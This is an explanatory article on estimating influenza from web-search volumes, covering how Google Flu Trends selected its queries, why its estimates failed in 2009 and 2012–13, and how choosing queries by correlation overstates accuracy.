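# Choosing search queries to track disease, and how the choice can inflate apparent accuracy

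## How are web searches used to estimate disease?

Web-search surveillance estimates how common a disease is in a population from how often people there search for certain words. Someone with a fever may type "flu symptoms" into a search engine days before seeing a doctor, or without ever seeing one, and the search engine logs the query at once. If such searches rise and fall with the illness, an analyst can estimate this week's level of disease while the health agency is still collecting reports. Most of the research is on influenza, but researchers have also applied the method to malaria, dengue, COVID-19 and several other diseases. The estimates depend on which words the analyst chooses to count. If the analyst keeps the words that happened to match past case figures, and then reports how well they match those figures, the method will usually look more accurate than it would be in use.

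The health researcher Gunther Eysenbach could not get query logs from Google, so during the 2004–05 flu season he bought an advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms". He reported in 2006 that clicks on it had anticipated Canada's official flu reports. *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance* (Polgreen, Chen and colleagues, 2008) reported that Yahoo query logs could predict rises in positive laboratory cultures for flu one to three weeks ahead, although within single regions of the United States the searches explained only about 38% of the variation on average. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) described the method behind Google Flu Trends, Google's public website of flu estimates.

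### Late figures, and what they measure

Official counts come late because they start as records in thousands of separate clinics. In the United States, about 4,000 outpatient providers report to CDC, the public health agency, each week how many patients they saw and how many had influenza-like illness (ILI), according to the agency's methods page, *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. CDC weights the state figures by population to estimate the national percentage of patients with ILI. When Ginsberg and colleagues wrote, CDC typically published with a lag of one to two weeks.

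The first published number may also change. Hospital figures, for example, are revised as staff link laboratory results to admission records, which takes time. Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019), in *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, tracked revisions to the rate of flu hospitalizations among Americans aged 18 to 49 for one midwinter week of the 2013–14 season. The rate was 1.1 in the first release, 1.9 in the next week's and 2.2 in the one after that. It settled at 2.4, so anyone working in real time that week had less than half the final figure.

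ILI is defined by symptoms. CDC counts a visit if the patient has a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) and a cough or sore throat. The definition requires no laboratory test, so other respiratory infections with the same symptoms also count. Until the 2021–22 season, CDC excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than influenza, so an ILI series that spans the change does not measure quite the same thing throughout. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) noted in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that ILI does not necessarily follow actual influenza infections. A search model may therefore track influenza badly even if it tracks ILI perfectly.

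The percentages are small, with a CDC national baseline of 3.1% of visits for the 2025–26 season. CDC calculates the baseline by averaging the percentages from weeks with little flu over three seasons and adding two standard deviations. France's Sentinel Network instead reports ILI as new cases per 100,000 inhabitants. *More Diseases Tracked by Using Google Trends* (Pelat, Turbelin and colleagues, 2009) compared that measure with French searches.

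A nowcast is an estimate of the present level of disease, made before official figures for the same week are available. Suppose that week 10 has just ended and the agency has published figures through week 8. An estimate for week 10 is a nowcast because the illness has already occurred, while an estimate for week 12 is a forecast. Kandula and colleagues also use the term "backcast" for a corrected version of a figure that the agency has already published but will probably revise, such as week 8's. A nowcast should improve on the obvious alternative, the persistence baseline, which assumes that this week's level equals the last one reported.

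### From searches to a number

Raw search counts would mislead because the total number of searches grows over time, regardless of how many people are ill. Analysts therefore use the query fraction, which is the number of searches for a term in a given place and week divided by all searches there that week. If 300 of every million searches in a state are for "flu symptoms", the query fraction is 0.03%. Ginsberg and colleagues used Google's own logs to calculate it for 50 million of the most common American queries. They treated each exact wording as a separate query, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" each had its own weekly series.

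Most researchers have no access to those logs, so they use Google Trends, a free public website that gives an index from 0 to 100. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, a 2025 review of 360 studies by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, explains how the index is calculated. Google takes the term's share of all searches at each point in time, sets the highest share in the request to 100, and expresses every other share as a percentage of that maximum.

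The scaling applies only within one request. If a term's query fraction over three weeks is 2, 4 and 3 per 10,000, the index values are 50, 100 and 75. If an outbreak then pushes the fraction to 8 per 10,000 in the fourth week and the analyst downloads all four weeks again, the values become 25, 50, 38 and 100. The first three values have halved, though the searches behind them are the same. When Google (2025) announced a new data service that keeps one scale across requests, it acknowledged the inconvenience of having to download the entire period every time to monitor a term on the website. The new service covers only a rolling window of about five years, and Google still limits it to selected testers.

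Google also works from a sample of searches, so each index value is an estimate with sampling error. It does not disclose the sample's size, and Hölzl and colleagues got no reply when they wrote to ask about the procedure. Google adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy and shows 0 for terms that very few people searched, so the graph for a rare term in a small region can be partly noise. Kandula and colleagues used a separate Google service for health-related terms, which comes closer to giving a true query fraction. It gives the probability that a search is for a given term, calculated from 10–15% of all searches.

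With any of these services, the analyst has to name the search term first. Google Correlate instead took a time series, such as weekly ILI percentages, and returned up to 100 queries whose history matched it best. To save time, it first searched the database approximately, then calculated exact distances only for the promising candidates. *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues, 2011) presented it as a way to choose queries without prior knowledge of the subject, and *Google Correlate expands to 49 additional countries* (Mohebbi, 2012) named Google Flu Trends as its inspiration. Kandula and colleagues gave it hospitalization rates for six age groups and obtained 280 terms.

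Google closed Correlate on 15 December 2019, according to a notice on Correlate's page cited in The Hans India's *20 Google Products and Services That Shut Down in 2019* (2019). Nobody outside Google can now rerun the query selections that researchers made with it.

### The basic model, with one week worked through

The simplest model has a single input and fits a straight line. In the version that Lampos, in *Mining online data for public health surveillance*, uses to explain the first Google Flu Trends, it reads:

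logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, and Q is the combined query fraction of the chosen terms. The analyst estimates β₀ and β₁ from past weeks for which both P and Q are known, usually by minimizing the squared errors. ε is the part of the illness figure that the searches don't explain. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of its odds. It stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the entire number line, so the model never estimates that fewer than 0% or more than 100% of visits were for ILI.

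In an invented example, fitting the model to past seasons gave β₀ = 2.1 and β₁ = 0.9. This week, people in the region make 20 million searches, 40,000 of them for the chosen terms, so Q = 0.002. The logit of Q is −6.21. Multiplying by 0.9 gives −5.59, and adding 2.1 gives −3.49. The analyst converts this back to a share by computing 1/(1 + e^3.49), which is about 0.030. The nowcast is that 3.0% of doctor visits this week are for ILI. Ten days later the agency publishes 3.4%, so the nowcast was 0.4 percentage points too low.

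If 80,000 people had searched for those terms, the nowcast would have been 5.4%. The equation gives the same result whether the extra 40,000 people have a fever or have just seen a news report. Ginsberg and colleagues warned of this problem, noting that a recall of a popular cold remedy could lead worried customers to search and set off a false alert.

### Where the terms come from

Most of the trouble lies in how an analyst chooses the search terms. In every study, the analyst assembles a candidate pool (all the terms under consideration), selects some of them, fits the model, and tests its estimates against official figures. The weeks used to select terms are the selection period, and the weeks used only to measure accuracy are the test period. A study that measures accuracy on weeks it also used to select terms has no clean test.

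Analysts choose search queries in three ways. In automatic correlation, a program measures how closely each candidate query tracks past case figures and keeps the best matches. In expert choice, people write down what they think patients would type. Pelat and colleagues, for example, had each team member list likely queries. With related queries, the analyst enters a seed term such as "flu" into Google Trends and adds other terms that people searched for alongside it.

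Studies can combine these methods, and a list that looks as if experts chose it may have involved much trial and error. Hölzl and colleagues warn that researchers who try many keywords and keep the best predictor run a high risk of finding spurious correlations, regardless of who proposed the keywords.

### Measuring accuracy

The most common score is the Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely two series rise and fall together. For estimates x and official values y, with means x̄ and ȳ,

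r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relation. Pelat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between French searches for chickenpox and recorded cases, and 0.90 for gastroenteritis.

Two other scores measure the size of the errors, in the same units as the disease figure. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between estimate and truth, ignoring its direction. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that one large miss costs more than several small ones. Correlation and error can give opposite verdicts, as five invented weeks show:

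| | Official ILI (%) | Estimate A (%) | Estimate B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Week 3 | 4 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Week 4 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Week 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| MAE (points) | | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| RMSE (points) | | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Estimate A correlates perfectly with the truth, but it is double the true value every week. A hospital that used it to plan beds would prepare for twice as many patients as it would get. Estimate B has a lower correlation, even though it is never more than half a point off. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found a milder overestimate in real US data for 2020–21, where predicted and observed ILI had a correlation of 0.70 but the predictions were too high on average.

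A model's accuracy score depends on which weeks it covers. In-sample accuracy is measured on the weeks used to fit the model. It overstates how well the model predicts, because fitting adjusts the model to match those weeks. Out-of-sample accuracy is measured on weeks not used in fitting. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, reported both. Adding Google Flu Trends data to a model of past flu levels cut the mean absolute error (MAE) by 14.4% in-sample and by between 16.0% and 52.7% out-of-sample. The gain can be larger out-of-sample because it is measured against the model without search data, whose error can also grow on new weeks.

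Cross-validation lets an analyst get out-of-sample scores without waiting for new data. The analyst divides the available weeks into parts, fits the model on all but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. Ginsberg and colleagues divided 128 weeks into four parts, each time fitting on 96 weeks and predicting the other 32. Some of the weeks used for fitting come later than the weeks being predicted, which is impossible when nowcasting in real time.

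## How did Google Flu Trends choose its queries, and how did they perform later?

Google's engineers chose their queries by automatic correlation, without starting from a list of flu words. Ginsberg and colleagues deliberately kept queries with no obvious connection to flu among their 50 million candidates, because heavy filtering might have removed useful ones. Keeping them also gave the team a check on the method. If the top-ranked queries had been unrelated to influenza, the team would have taken that as evidence that the approach was invalid.

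### From 50 million queries to 45

CDC divided the country into nine regions and published a weekly ILI percentage for each during the flu season. Between 28 September 2003 and 11 March 2007, that gave 128 usable weeks per region. The program scored each query as follows:

1. In one region, it ran the four-part cross-validation with that single query's fraction as the model's only input. Comparing the estimates with CDC's figures in each left-out part gave four correlations.
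2. It did the same in the other eight regions, for a total of 36 correlations.
3. It applied Fisher's transformation to each correlation and took the mean of the 36 results.

Fisher's transformation is z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. It spreads out correlations that bunch up just below 1, where a small gain in r can mean a much closer fit. An r of 0.50 becomes 0.55, 0.90 becomes 1.47, and 0.99 becomes 2.65, so going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises a query's score by more than going from 0.50 to 0.90. Averaging over nine regions made it harder for a query to rank highly by chance, because it had to fit in all of them.

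Ginsberg and colleagues counted 450 million fitted models, one for each query in each region, and spread the work over hundreds of machines. (Counting the four fits in each region separately would make it 1.8 billion.)

To decide how many of the ranked queries to keep, they added up the query fractions of the top-ranked queries, trying lists of different lengths, and checked how well each total estimated ILI in the left-out weeks. The top 45 queries gave the best result. Performance fell steeply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

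Google Flu Trends added up the queries' fractions without giving each query its own coefficient, so a popular query affected the estimate more than a rare one, even if the rare one tracked flu better.

All 45 queries appeared to have some connection with flu, though often a loose one. Eleven concerned complications of influenza and eight concerned cold and flu remedies. Only 13 were names for influenza or descriptions of its symptoms, and they made up about 18% of the list's search volume, compared with 37% for the complications. Of the next 55 queries, 19 were unrelated to influenza, including searches about high school basketball, and these 19 made up more than half of the search volume for the 55.

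The published method scored queries about basketball the same way as queries about fever, and excluded them because they ranked below the cut-off. It included no step in which Google's engineers removed them by hand, contrary to a common retelling. With 50 million candidate queries and only 128 weeks of data to match, some irrelevant queries were bound to score well.

### What the final 42 weeks tested

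Ginsberg and colleagues used the same 128 weeks to rank the queries, to set their number at 45 and to fit the final model. That final fit pooled 1,152 points from all nine regions and gave a mean correlation of 0.90. During cross-validation, each fit left out some weeks, but the team then used the scores on those left-out weeks to choose the queries and how many to include. They chose 45 because it scored highest, so that score isn't a clean measure of accuracy.

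The developers of Google Flu Trends also tested the model on 42 later weeks of data per region, from 18 March 2007 to 11 May 2008, which they had not used in any earlier step. The correlation averaged 0.97 across the regions and ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. For the same 42 weeks, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with figures from the state of Utah.

Google Flu Trends did better on new data than on the data used to fit it, which is unusual. The most likely reason is that the fitting weeks covered four winters and the test covered essentially one. Over several winters, a model has to get their relative heights right as well as the rise and fall within each. An estimate tested on a single winter has much of what it needs for a high correlation if it rises in autumn and falls in spring.

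The 0.97 correlation is legitimate, but it is based on little evidence. Nine regions with 42 weeks each make 378 points, but all nine were going through the same ordinary flu season. During that season, the engineers were also running preliminary versions of the model and sharing the results with CDC every week. They didn't use data from those weeks to fit the model, but they could see how the test season was going while they designed it.

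### The 2009 pandemic

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008. The following spring, when flu is normally fading, a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written by a team from Google and the CDC, compared the original model with the replacement Google introduced on 24 September 2009.

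In the first wave, from late March to early August, the original model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.290 with CDC's figures, compared with 0.945 for the updated model. But Google had trained the updated model on data up to 13 September 2009, which includes the whole wave. The 0.945 therefore shows that Google could find queries to fit the wave once it was over, but not that the updated model would have detected the wave in April.

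The second wave, from August to December, is a better test because only its first six weeks were in the training data. For this wave, the updated model had a correlation of 0.985 and a typical error (RMSE) of 0.7 percentage points. The original model got the timing roughly right, with a correlation of 0.916, but it got the size of the wave badly wrong, with an RMSE of 2.3 percentage points.

Even the 0.290 correlation depends on which weeks are counted. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May because of the enormous media attention. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, started in late April and included those weeks. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, and got 0.91 for the same model in the same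 wave. A correlation of 0.290 corresponds to an R² of about 0.08. The choice of weeks probably explains most of the difference.

Despite the 0.91 correlation, Olson and colleagues found that the original model had greatly underestimated the spring wave. They estimated how much ILI there would have been without an epidemic, and added up each week's excess over that baseline. For the spring wave, the excess in the model's national estimates was 3% of the excess in CDC's data. The correlation was high because the estimates rose and fell with CDC's data, but the rise was so small that anyone reading the website would have seen no epidemic.

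The updated model, applied retrospectively to the same spring, recovered 94% of the excess. Google then replaced the old estimates with the new ones. From September 2009, visitors who looked up that spring saw a curve that followed the pandemic well, though the system running at the time had missed it.

### Which queries failed

The two models had little in common. The original had about 40 queries by Cook and colleagues' count and the update about 160, and they shared just 11. Those 11 supplied half of the updated model's search volume, but only 11% of the original's. The share of volume in each category shows how much the emphasis moved:

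| Category | Example | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza complication | "pnumonia" | 42% | 6% |
| Symptoms of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Specific flu symptom | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
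| Term for influenza | "influenza a" | under 1% | 3% |

Most of the original model's search volume came from queries about things that tend to accompany flu in an ordinary winter. To find out why the model's estimates were too low during the 2009 pandemic, Cook and colleagues built small models from one category, or one query, at a time. All but one of the categories gave estimates that were too low during the pandemic. Estimates from complications, the largest category, were too low throughout. Before 2009, searches for "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had all followed influenza-like illness. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track CDC's figures closely, while the other two dropped well below them. Searches for the name of the illness rose in the early months, but that category made up only about 1% of the model's volume,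 too little to raise the estimate.

Cook and colleagues offered several possible reasons. People searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia during the pandemic. They may also use different words for a flu caught in summer, and they may have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which would raise CDC's figure without any change in searching. Whatever the reasons, the selection method had no basis for ranking "symptoms of flu" above "symptoms of bronchitis", because both had tracked ILI well in every season it used. It also could not have picked "swine flu", which had no history of following ILI.

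Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic, except for the original model in the first wave. They relied heavily on correlation to reach this conclusion. Olson and colleagues objected that correlations above 0.90 often occurred in periods when the models greatly misestimated the size of an epidemic.

### The winter of 2012–13

Judged by correlation, the updated model did reasonably well nationally in its first two winters after the pandemic. Then in 2012–13 it put the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, when CDC's peak was 6.1%. By Olson and colleagues' measure of excess illness, the estimate for the season was 2.68 times too high nationally, 2.08 times too high in the Mid-Atlantic states and 2.96 times too high in New York City. The estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before CDC's data did and peaked three weeks late, although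 R² was 0.90.

Because the two peaks fell in different weeks, comparing them understates the problem. Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the episode, put the figures side by side week by week. They also re-ran the season with alternatives, two of which appear here:

| Week starting | CDC (%) | Live model (%) | Same model, retrained on 2003–12 (%) | Elastic Net (%) |
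|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| 30 December | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| 6 January | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| 13 January | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| 20 January | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |

In the week of 13 January the live estimate was 6.04 percentage points too high. Elastic Net, in the last column, is a regression method that gives each query its own coefficient and sets most coefficients to zero.

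Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the estimate for the first week of 2012 was already about 65% above CDC's figure. Few people noticed, because there was so little flu that winter that the error came to about one percentage point. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013.

Olson and colleagues compared each model's fit during the period used to build it with its fit afterwards. Nationally, R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the original model and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the update. In the Mid-Atlantic, the original model's R² fell from 0.79 to 0.27, while in New York City the updated model's rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The fitting-period scores were a poor guide to later ones, but the drop can't all be attributed to query-selection bias. The later periods include a pandemic and a very unusual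 winter, which might have hurt even a perfectly chosen set of queries.

### Why were the estimates so high?

Copeland and colleagues thought the model overestimated flu in 2012–13 because heavy news coverage had led worried people to search, whether or not they were ill. Google already had "spike detectors" that compared each query's latest count with its expected range and removed sudden jumps. But the engineers had designed them for ordinary news stories, whose effect usually lasts three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season. Publicity had also affected a query when the service launched in 2008. The New York Times printed one of the queries the model used, and searches for it rose immediately. Google gave this as its reason for keeping the list secret.

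The weekly figures fit this explanation fairly well. Between the weeks of 23 December and 13 January, CDC's percentage of patients seeing doctors about flu fell by a quarter, while Google's estimate rose by a third because something was making people search more.

Lazer and colleagues doubted that media coverage explained the errors. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic had also received heavy coverage, probably heavier, yet the 2009 model's estimates for both periods were relatively good. Google's chart comparing news volume with the model's errors was labelled 2004 to 2013, but its news data appeared to begin only in 2010, after both episodes. A burst of coverage in early 2013 also didn't explain the large proportional errors of the winter before. These are good objections to the claim that media coverage was the whole explanation, but weaker ones to the claim that it made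 the January 2013 error worse.

Lazer and colleagues partly blamed the errors on Google's constant changes to its search engine, which can alter what people type. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches alongside its results, and in February 2012 it began to list possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms. Either change could have led the same number of sick people to make more flu-related searches. The long run of overestimates began in August 2011, two months after the first change, which is suggestive but circumstantial. An outsider would have needed the list of queries to investigate further. Lazer and colleagues also accused the Flu Trends engineers of "big data hubris" for ignoring CDC's recent reports, which could have shown them that the estimates were running high.

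Neglect also contributed to the error. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year and would continue to do so. Copeland and colleagues acknowledged that it hadn't, because the 2009 model had done well in the seasons that followed. The American model therefore went into the winter of 2012–13 with queries that Google had chosen more than three years before. Retraining would have roughly halved the model's average overestimate over the five weeks in the table, from 4.6 percentage points to 2.4.

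Elastic Net missed by an average of only 1.1 points in those weeks, but Google's engineers compared several methods after the season, when they knew the right answer. Picking the method that would have done best in 2012–13 and quoting its error for that season repeats the mistake of choosing queries on the test data. The low error is therefore weak evidence that the choice of method matters more than the date of the last update.

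Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) ran a fairer comparison in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*. The team included members of Google's Flu Trends group and had access to the original search data. For each season from 2008–09 to 2012–13, they chose the queries afresh and rebuilt the original model using only earlier seasons, then tested it on that season. If the original model had failed only because it wasn't updated, this version should have done well in every season.

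The model with fresh queries had an average error of 9.5% of the true value in 2012–13, but 33.1% in 2011–12 and 30.8% in 2008–09. Over 21 weeks of 2011–12 when its estimates were much too high, the largest contributor was the query "rsv", short for respiratory syncytial virus, a different infection that also circulates in winter. It supplied 24.5% of the signal, while "flu symptoms" supplied 17.5% and the cough medicine benzonatate 6.2%. Fresh queries had not helped because the method had again picked searches that tend to rise when flu does, then let the most popular of them dominate the total.

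Using the same search data, Elastic Net had an error of 9.8% that season. It used 316 queries, compared with 66 in the rebuilt original, and gave no weight to any of the original's five most influential queries. The searches therefore still contained enough information for a good estimate despite any changes Google had made to its results pages, which limits how much of the original model's error those changes can explain.

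The two re-runs of 2012–13 are hard to reconcile. Lampos and colleagues rebuilt the model and its error was small, while Copeland and colleagues' retrained version still gave estimates that were far too high in January. Copeland and colleagues don't specify whether they chose new queries or only refitted the old ones, a choice that could explain the difference.

No single cause explains all the failures. The errors in the winter of 2012–13 seem to have come from a surge of searches by worried people combined with an outdated set of queries, and a newer set might have avoided the largest errors. Neither publicity nor outdated queries explain the 2009 failure, because the original model was a few months old and its estimates were too low despite the publicity. Outdated queries can't explain the rebuilt model's failure in 2011–12 either. In both cases, the method had chosen queries about other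 illnesses because they had risen and fallen with flu in the past, and it gave them a large share of the total.

### What Google changed

Google revised the American model in August 2013. Copeland and colleagues described two improvements, which were using a measure of news coverage to reduce the influence of affected queries and replacing the simple sum with Elastic Net. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* reported that Google would use the peak of the 2012–13 season to lower the estimates. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, the Google engineer Stefansen (2014) described the 2013–14 model as a retrained version of the original method, which is hard to reconcile with a switch to Elastic Net. He also wrote that Google had retrained the original model once a year, which contradicts his earlier paper with Copeland.

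Lazer and colleagues compared the old and new estimates for six weeks in which they had both, and the new ones averaged about 12% lower. In 2013–14 the estimates were above CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues questioned whether Google had found a better link between searches and illness or had just scaled its estimates down.

They also had trouble checking. Google had published a file that was supposed to show the 2009 model applied to earlier years. The file gave 1.458% for 20 September 2009, while the main website gave 4.254% and the CDC's figure was 4.2158%. They used an archived copy of the site to work out that the file held the 2008 model's results under the wrong label. The feedback form led to a notice that Google would not be able to reply, and they could not reach the engineers.

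For 2014–15, Google stopped relying on searches alone. Stefansen announced a model that would take in CDC's figures as the season progressed, as many of the best methods in the literature already did. The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014) linked the overhaul to criticism of the repeated overestimates. Outside researchers also worked on query selection: Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google*, proposed a version that reselected its queries and updated the model every week.

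Google's final model lasted one season. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) found that it was not markedly better than its predecessors. Its mean squared error, averaged over the country and its regions, was 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the service the year before, 5.85 in 2012–13 and 0.35 in 2011–12. They argued that the 2012–13 season had given the service a worse reputation than it deserved. Outside that season, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of CDC's own first figures, which also contain errors. Their argument fairly corrects the idea that the estimates were worthless, but a health official in January 2013 could not have known that the season was exceptional.

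In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would stop maintaining the public website. It left the historical estimates online and offered its search data to the CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital so they could build their own models. Kandula and Shaman noted that Google gave no reason for the closure.

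## Why does choosing queries by correlation overstate accuracy?

A query can match past flu figures because sick people type it, or by chance. Correlation alone doesn't distinguish the two, so an analyst who keeps the best matches from a large pool of queries will pick some of each. Only the matches that come from sick people searching are likely to continue in later weeks, so a model built on the chosen queries is less accurate in use than on the weeks used to choose them. The size of the drop depends mainly on how many queries the analyst tried and how many independent observations the queries had to match.

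### The luckiest of 50 million queries

Suppose every query in the pool is pure noise. Each has a true correlation of zero with flu, but its measured correlation over a limited number of weeks will be somewhat above or below zero. Fisher's transformation, which Google's engineers used when averaging their scores, makes it easy to calculate how far. *Assessing time series correlation significance* (Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani, 2024) gives the standard result. If two unrelated series each have n independent observations, the transformed correlation z roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3), which is called the standard error of z.

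With 128 weeks, the standard error is 1/√125, or 0.089. A single random query has only about a 2% chance of a correlation above 0.18, which is two standard errors above zero. But the largest of 50 million draws from a normal distribution is typically about 5.5 standard errors above the mean, so the highest of 50 million random queries would typically have z = 5.5 × 0.089 = 0.49. Converting back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives a correlation of about 0.46.

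If the pool has only 100 queries, the luckiest is typically about 2.5 standard errors out, and its correlation is 0.22.

A correlation of 0.46 is far below the 0.90 being sought. But the calculation assumes that the 128 weeks are independent, and weekly flu figures are far from independent.

### How many independent weeks are there?

Flu rises and falls gradually, so last week's level is a good guide to this week's. Search volumes for many subjects also change gradually. Two smooth curves can match closely by sharing only a few broad movements, without the week-by-week agreement that jagged curves would need.

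Statisticians allow for this by replacing n with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would leave the same room for luck. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give a formula that Bartlett proposed in 1935:

effective n = n × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

Here a is the correlation between one series and the same series a week earlier, and b is the same correlation for the other series. The formula assumes that the two series are unrelated and that each week depends directly only on the week before. If a and b are both 0.91, then ab is 0.83 and 128 weeks contain only as much information as 12 independent observations. The standard error rises to 1/√9, or 0.33. Of 50 million queries, the one that correlates best by chance now has z = 1.83, which is a correlation of 0.95.

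The table repeats the calculation for other cases. An effective sample of 40 corresponds to a week-to-week correlation of 0.72 in both series.

| Random queries tried | Luckiest, in standard errors | r with 128 independent weeks | r with 40 | r with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 50 million | 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The strongest correlation likely to arise by chance increases only slowly with the number of queries tested. An analyst with 100 candidate queries and the equivalent of 12 independent observations can expect a stronger chance correlation than one with 50 million candidates and 128 independent weeks. A short candidate list therefore only partly protects against chance matches when the flu record covers a few winters.

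Afyouni and colleagues used brain scans, rather than searches, to show how misleading it is to ignore the dependence between time points. They correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with the activity of 114 regions in another person's. Both people were at rest and their brain activity had no reason to be correlated, so about 6 of the 114 correlations should have passed the usual 5% test for statistical significance by chance. Instead, 40 passed when the researchers treated every time point as independent, and 3 passed after they corrected for the dependence.

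The figure of 12 is an illustration, not an estimate for Google's data. Such a number is hard to estimate well when it is small. In simulations, Medrano and colleagues found that every method they compared became biased or erratic when a series was short relative to how slowly it changed, as is usual with a few seasons of flu data. The normal approximation is also crude with only 12 observations. The exact distribution for normally distributed data puts the highest chance correlation among 50 million queries nearer to 0.98.

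The calculation also treats the candidate queries as independent, although similar ones such as "flu indications" and "indications of flu" are not. This assumption matters less than it might seem. If the 50 million queries amounted to only 50,000 distinct ones, the highest correlation expected by chance would still be 0.36 over 128 independent weeks and 0.88 over 12. Google also required queries to fit the data in nine regions, but this gave less protection than nine independent tests would, because the regions had similar winters.

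Simulations confirm the general pattern. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) took 60 independent observations of one random variable and found its strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any of the other variables. Over 1,000 repetitions at each size, this correlation was stronger with 6,400 variables than with 800. The arithmetic above would put the typical values at about 0.41 for 800 variables and 0.47 for 6,400.

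Luck can also inflate the measured correlation of queries that do track flu. Suppose that 100 queries all have a true correlation of 0.80 with flu. With 12 effective observations, and luck that differs from query to query, the highest measured correlation will be about 0.96. An analyst who chooses that query has found a useful one but overstates its correlation by 0.16, and this excess is the query-selection bias.

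### Adding queries together

Most models combine several queries, which gives luck more to work with. Each lucky query is partly flu-shaped and partly noise. When the analyst adds several together, the flu-shaped parts reinforce one another and much of the noise cancels. If k queries each have correlation r with the flu series and are otherwise unrelated, the correlation of their sum is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

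Among 50 million random queries compared with disease levels over 128 fully independent weeks, the 45 with the highest correlations would average about 0.42 by chance alone, and their sum would have a correlation of about 0.95. Among 100 random queries, the top ten would average about 0.16, and their sum would reach 0.45.

Google's model had a correlation of 0.90 over the period used to choose its 45 queries. This was weak evidence that the queries would do well later, because in any one region, a sum of 45 meaningless queries could have had as high a correlation. Google's queries did do well in a later winter, so they were certainly not all noise.

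*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) calculates how good a fit chance alone can produce when a program may pick a given number of variables from a larger set and weight them freely. It applies this to data on 90 people, where the task was to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method kept 25 of them, and its fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. The best 25 out of 47,292 unrelated measurements would typically reach 0.995, so the fit was no better than chance could achieve. The largest model to beat the chance benchmark had only three measurements and a correlation of 0.70.

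The benchmark is strict because it assumes a search for the best possible set of 25, which the selection method did not carry out. A fit that falls short of it may therefore still reflect a real relationship. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend caution, a larger sample or a better selection method. For weekly disease data, however, their benchmark would be too lenient in one respect, because it assumes that the observations are independent.

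### Why cross-validation after selection does not help

Cross-validation avoids this problem only if the left-out data played no part in choosing the queries. Suppose an analyst ranks all the queries on the full 128 weeks, keeps the best, and then runs four-part cross-validation on those. Each round refits the slope and intercept without the left-out weeks, but the queries were chosen because they matched all 128 weeks, including those left out. If the highest correlation among random queries was 0.46 over the whole period, that query's correlation will average roughly 0.46 in the left-out parts too, but zero on new data.

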